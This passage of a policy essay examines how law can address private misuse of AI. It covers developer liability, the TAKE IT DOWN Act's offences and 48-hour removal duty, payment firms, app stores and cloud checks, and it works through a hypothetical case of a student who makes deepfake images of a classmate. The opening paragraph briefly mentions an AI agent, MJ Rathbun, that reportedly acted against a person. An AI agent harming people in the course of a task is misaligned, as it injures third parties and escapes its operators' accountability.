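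The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could help in a case like that of the agent MJ Rathbun, whose operator was anonymous, so the victim had nobody obvious to sue. But the agent reportedly used models from several companies, and a court would have to decide which one was responsible. For an open-weight model, the court would also have to decide how far the developer should be liable for a version that someone else had altered. Developers liable for every altered version might stop publishing weights. A narrower rule could limit liability to behaviour that the developer's own tests should have revealed.

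Strict domestic rules may also encourage developers to publish abroad, or let foreign developers take their place. This objection is stronger for open-weight models than for almost any other product, because people can download them from another country in minutes and the most capable ones already come from China. The usual reply is that foreign developers will accept some American rules to keep American customers. That seems right for large companies that sell hosted access, but a government has little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights and earns its revenue elsewhere.

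### Crimes that anyone can commit

Criminal law applies to private users without having to define "deployer". Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in a US federal prison whether the fraudster writes his own emails or has a chatbot write them. Federal laws against hacking and cyberstalking apply to hobbyists and companies alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, two of the most predictable misuses of AI, were already illegal.

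Lawmakers therefore need to add offences only where AI makes possible something that older laws don't cover. Congress did this with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent, including "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. If the victim is an adult, the publisher must have intended or caused harm, and faces up to two years in prison. If the victim is a child, the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

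The first conviction came in April 2026, when a man in Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, along with cyberstalking and other crimes. The other charges suggest older laws already covered much of his behaviour. The new offence is more useful against someone who posts a single image and never contacts the victim, because stalking laws generally require a pattern of conduct.

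The Act does not cover making an image and keeping it, so a man who creates sexual deepfakes of a colleague and shows nobody commits no offence under it. In 2025 Parliament went further for England and Wales and made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A creation offence can apply to a private user before he shares anything. The police will usually discover the offence only when they search a computer for another reason, but a victim who hears about the images early can report a crime.

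Some proposals would add less to existing law. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would ban using AI or similar technology to impersonate a real or imaginary person with intent to defraud, but wire fraud law already covers most of this conduct. The bill had not passed either house when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it in August. The bill's plans for cooperation with foreign police may matter more than the new offence, because many fraudsters work from abroad.

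### When punishment comes too late

Punishment after the event has a large advantage over a permit or a test because the careful majority can run models without first proving that they are not fraudsters. It works best when somebody notices the harm, evidence connects it to a person, and that person can pay compensation or serve a proportionate sentence. The case of a scammer who uses a faked voice to take $5,000 from a pensioner over the phone can meet these conditions, because the bank has a record of the transfer and a court can order repayment if the police find the culprit.

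The size of the necessary penalty depends on how likely the offender is to be caught. For someone who weighs the risk in money, a fine deters only if it is at least as large as this:

necessary penalty = harm ÷ chance of being caught

If the police catch one fraudster in ten, the penalty for a $5,000 fraud has to be $50,000 to deter it, which is a lot for most people but not absurd. At the same odds, a private hacker who caused $1 billion in damage would have to face a $10 billion penalty. No individual can pay that, so the penalty threatens him with no more than the loss of whatever he owns. The same limit applied at a much smaller scale to Michael DiCiurcio, the Philadelphia drone pilot who told a television station "I have nothing".

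The threat of prison helps because people without money can still lose their freedom. But sentences have a maximum, and someone already prepared to risk it has no further reason to hold back. The threat also does little to discourage someone who doesn't expect to cause harm, like the man who lost sight of his drone near the Los Angeles fires. And a prison sentence can't undo a death or recall an engineered virus. For harms on that scale, the law has to act beforehand, when the model's developer is the easiest party to find.

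Sexual images fall between the fraud and the virus. The victim is one identifiable person who often knows the culprit, so the police have a place to start. But a published image can circulate for years after the trial, so Congress paired the criminal offence with a duty to remove images.

### Websites, cloud companies and payment firms

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required websites and apps that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties against the business that runs the site or app, which is much easier to find than the person who uploaded the image. The victim does not have to wait for a prosecution.

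Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that 48 hours is too short for a site to check a request. The Act protects a site that removes lawful material in good faith, but not one that wrongly leaves an illegal image up, so the safe choice is to remove anything somebody complains about. A politician could use a false request to remove an embarrassing but genuine photograph. Lawmakers could reduce this serious flaw by penalising false requests and giving the person who posted the material a quick appeal. The flaw doesn't justify going back to the situation before the Act, when a woman might write to a website for months without an answer.

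The removal duty covers pictures but not the models that produce them. A site that hosts a model trained to depict a particular woman can keep it online even after every image made with it is gone. Lawmakers could extend the duty so that people could demand the removal of models built to imitate them. The deepfake models that researchers counted in 2025 averaged around 430 downloads each, so removing a model early could prevent hundreds of downloads.

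Commercial pressure led Civitai, the site that hosted most of those models, to ban models of real people without a government order. Its card processor dropped it in May 2025, and the ban followed within days. But users had saved copies, and by July more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face. The ban still helped somewhat, since casual users will not always follow a model to a new site. A duty on every large host would work better than pressure on one, though some people would then move to foreign sites or private chat groups.

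Payment firms can do the most about services that charge. Sites that charge customers to generate child abuse imagery need a way to take payment, and a card company can cut off many of them at once. The objection is that payment firms are poor judges of speech. In July 2025, after a campaign that targeted payment companies, the game store itch.io hid thousands of adult games, many of them legal, from its search results. The developers could not appeal to a court. A law that required payment firms to refuse specific illegal services, and gave sellers a right of appeal, would leave the firms less discretion than they have now. It would not affect free models, which involve no payments.

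App stores can also reduce private risk. Apple and Google can remove an app that undresses people in photographs, and most teenagers will not go to the trouble of installing an image model on a computer instead. Governments can use ordinary lawsuits against websites that offer the same service. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. The app stores and websites are businesses that serve private users, so a government can act against them without deciding what those users may do.

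Cloud companies could do more to reduce the risk from hacking than from deepfakes, because hacking is more likely to require one of the largest open-weight models, and a private individual would normally have to rent the hardware to run one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train the most powerful models. A similar check could apply to anyone who rents enough hardware to run a very large model.

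A strong objection to monitoring what customers do with rented machines is that it would expose the business secrets and private conversations of everybody who uses the cloud. A rule could instead require cloud companies to check only who is renting and how much. Without reading customers' data, the company could then give the police a name after an attack, much as a drone's registration number leads to its owner. Criminals could still rent from a company in another country, use a stolen identity or hire machines in small batches, so the check would catch careless people more often than professional gangs.

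People who use AI to commit fraud usually need to reach an audience. A fake video of a famous investor does little damage until somebody pays to show it to a million people, and the company selling the advertising can check who is paying. Steptoe lists a proposal for procedures to verify advertisers' identities and detect fraudulent advertisements. These checks would also burden honest small advertisers, who might have to send identity documents before promoting a cake stall.

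### A student and his classmate

Suppose a 20-year-old student downloads a free, open-weight image model to his own computer. He retrains it on photographs from the social media page of a classmate, also 20, and uses it to make realistic sexual images of her without her knowledge. A week later he posts the images on a public forum to humiliate her. He earns no money from this.

Under a law that regulates only professional deployers and has no other provisions, he owes nothing at any stage. The model is on his computer, the purpose is personal, and he is not a deployer. Neither the developer nor the forum is using the model, so they owe nothing either. The classmate would have to rely on whatever other laws her country has. (The EU's actual law is less bare than this. If making the images is a crime where he lives, the European Commission would probably treat him as a deployer.)

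Suppose the law has a conditional exception for private use, like the one for hobby drones. To stay exempt, a person has to take a 20-minute course, leave any identifying marks on the images and make no sexual images of real people without their consent. A student who makes one such image loses the exception, comes under a deployer's full duties and can be fined, even if he never shows the image to anyone.

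This is better for the classmate in principle, but in practice no regulator can see what the student is doing, and the classmate will probably learn of it only when the images reach the forum. If ten million private users took the course, they would spend a total of more than three million hours on it, and the student could take it and still make the images. The useful part of the exception is the fine for making the images, which an ordinary offence of creating them could provide without the course.

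Combining developer duties with criminal law gives a woman depicted in fake intimate images more protection, though less than it first seems. Duties modelled on SB 53 would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An image model trained for 150,000 chip-hours at 10¹⁴ operations a second used 5.4 × 10²² operations, about 1/1,850 of that threshold. To help her, the duty would have to depend on the type of harm instead of the size of the model. The EU's new ban comes closer because it covers systems that readily produce intimate images of real people and lack reasonable safeguards. A developer could comply partly by leaving sexual images out of the training data, although a determined person could later train the model on them.

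When the student posts the pictures, he commits a federal crime in the United States and faces up to two years in prison. If the classmate asks the forum to remove the pictures, it must do so within 48 hours, but copies that other students have already saved will remain on their phones.

| | Deployer-only law | Conditional private exception | Developer duties and US criminal law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
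| Developer of the image model | Nothing | Nothing | Reasonable safeguards, but only if the duty covers small models |
| Site that hosts the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless lawmakers add a duty for hosts |
| Student, when he makes the images | Nothing | A deployer's duties, and a possible fine | No offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Student, when he posts them | Nothing | A deployer's duties, and a possible fine | Up to two years in prison |
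| Forum | Nothing | Nothing | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request |

The combination leaves a gap of one week between the day he makes the images and the day he posts them. Making it a crime to create such images, as England and Wales have done, would close that gap in law. If a friend saw the pictures on his screen that week and told the classmate, she could then go to the police before they spread. The gap is already much smaller for children. If she had been 17, making a realistic sexual image of her would have been a serious federal crime, even for private use.
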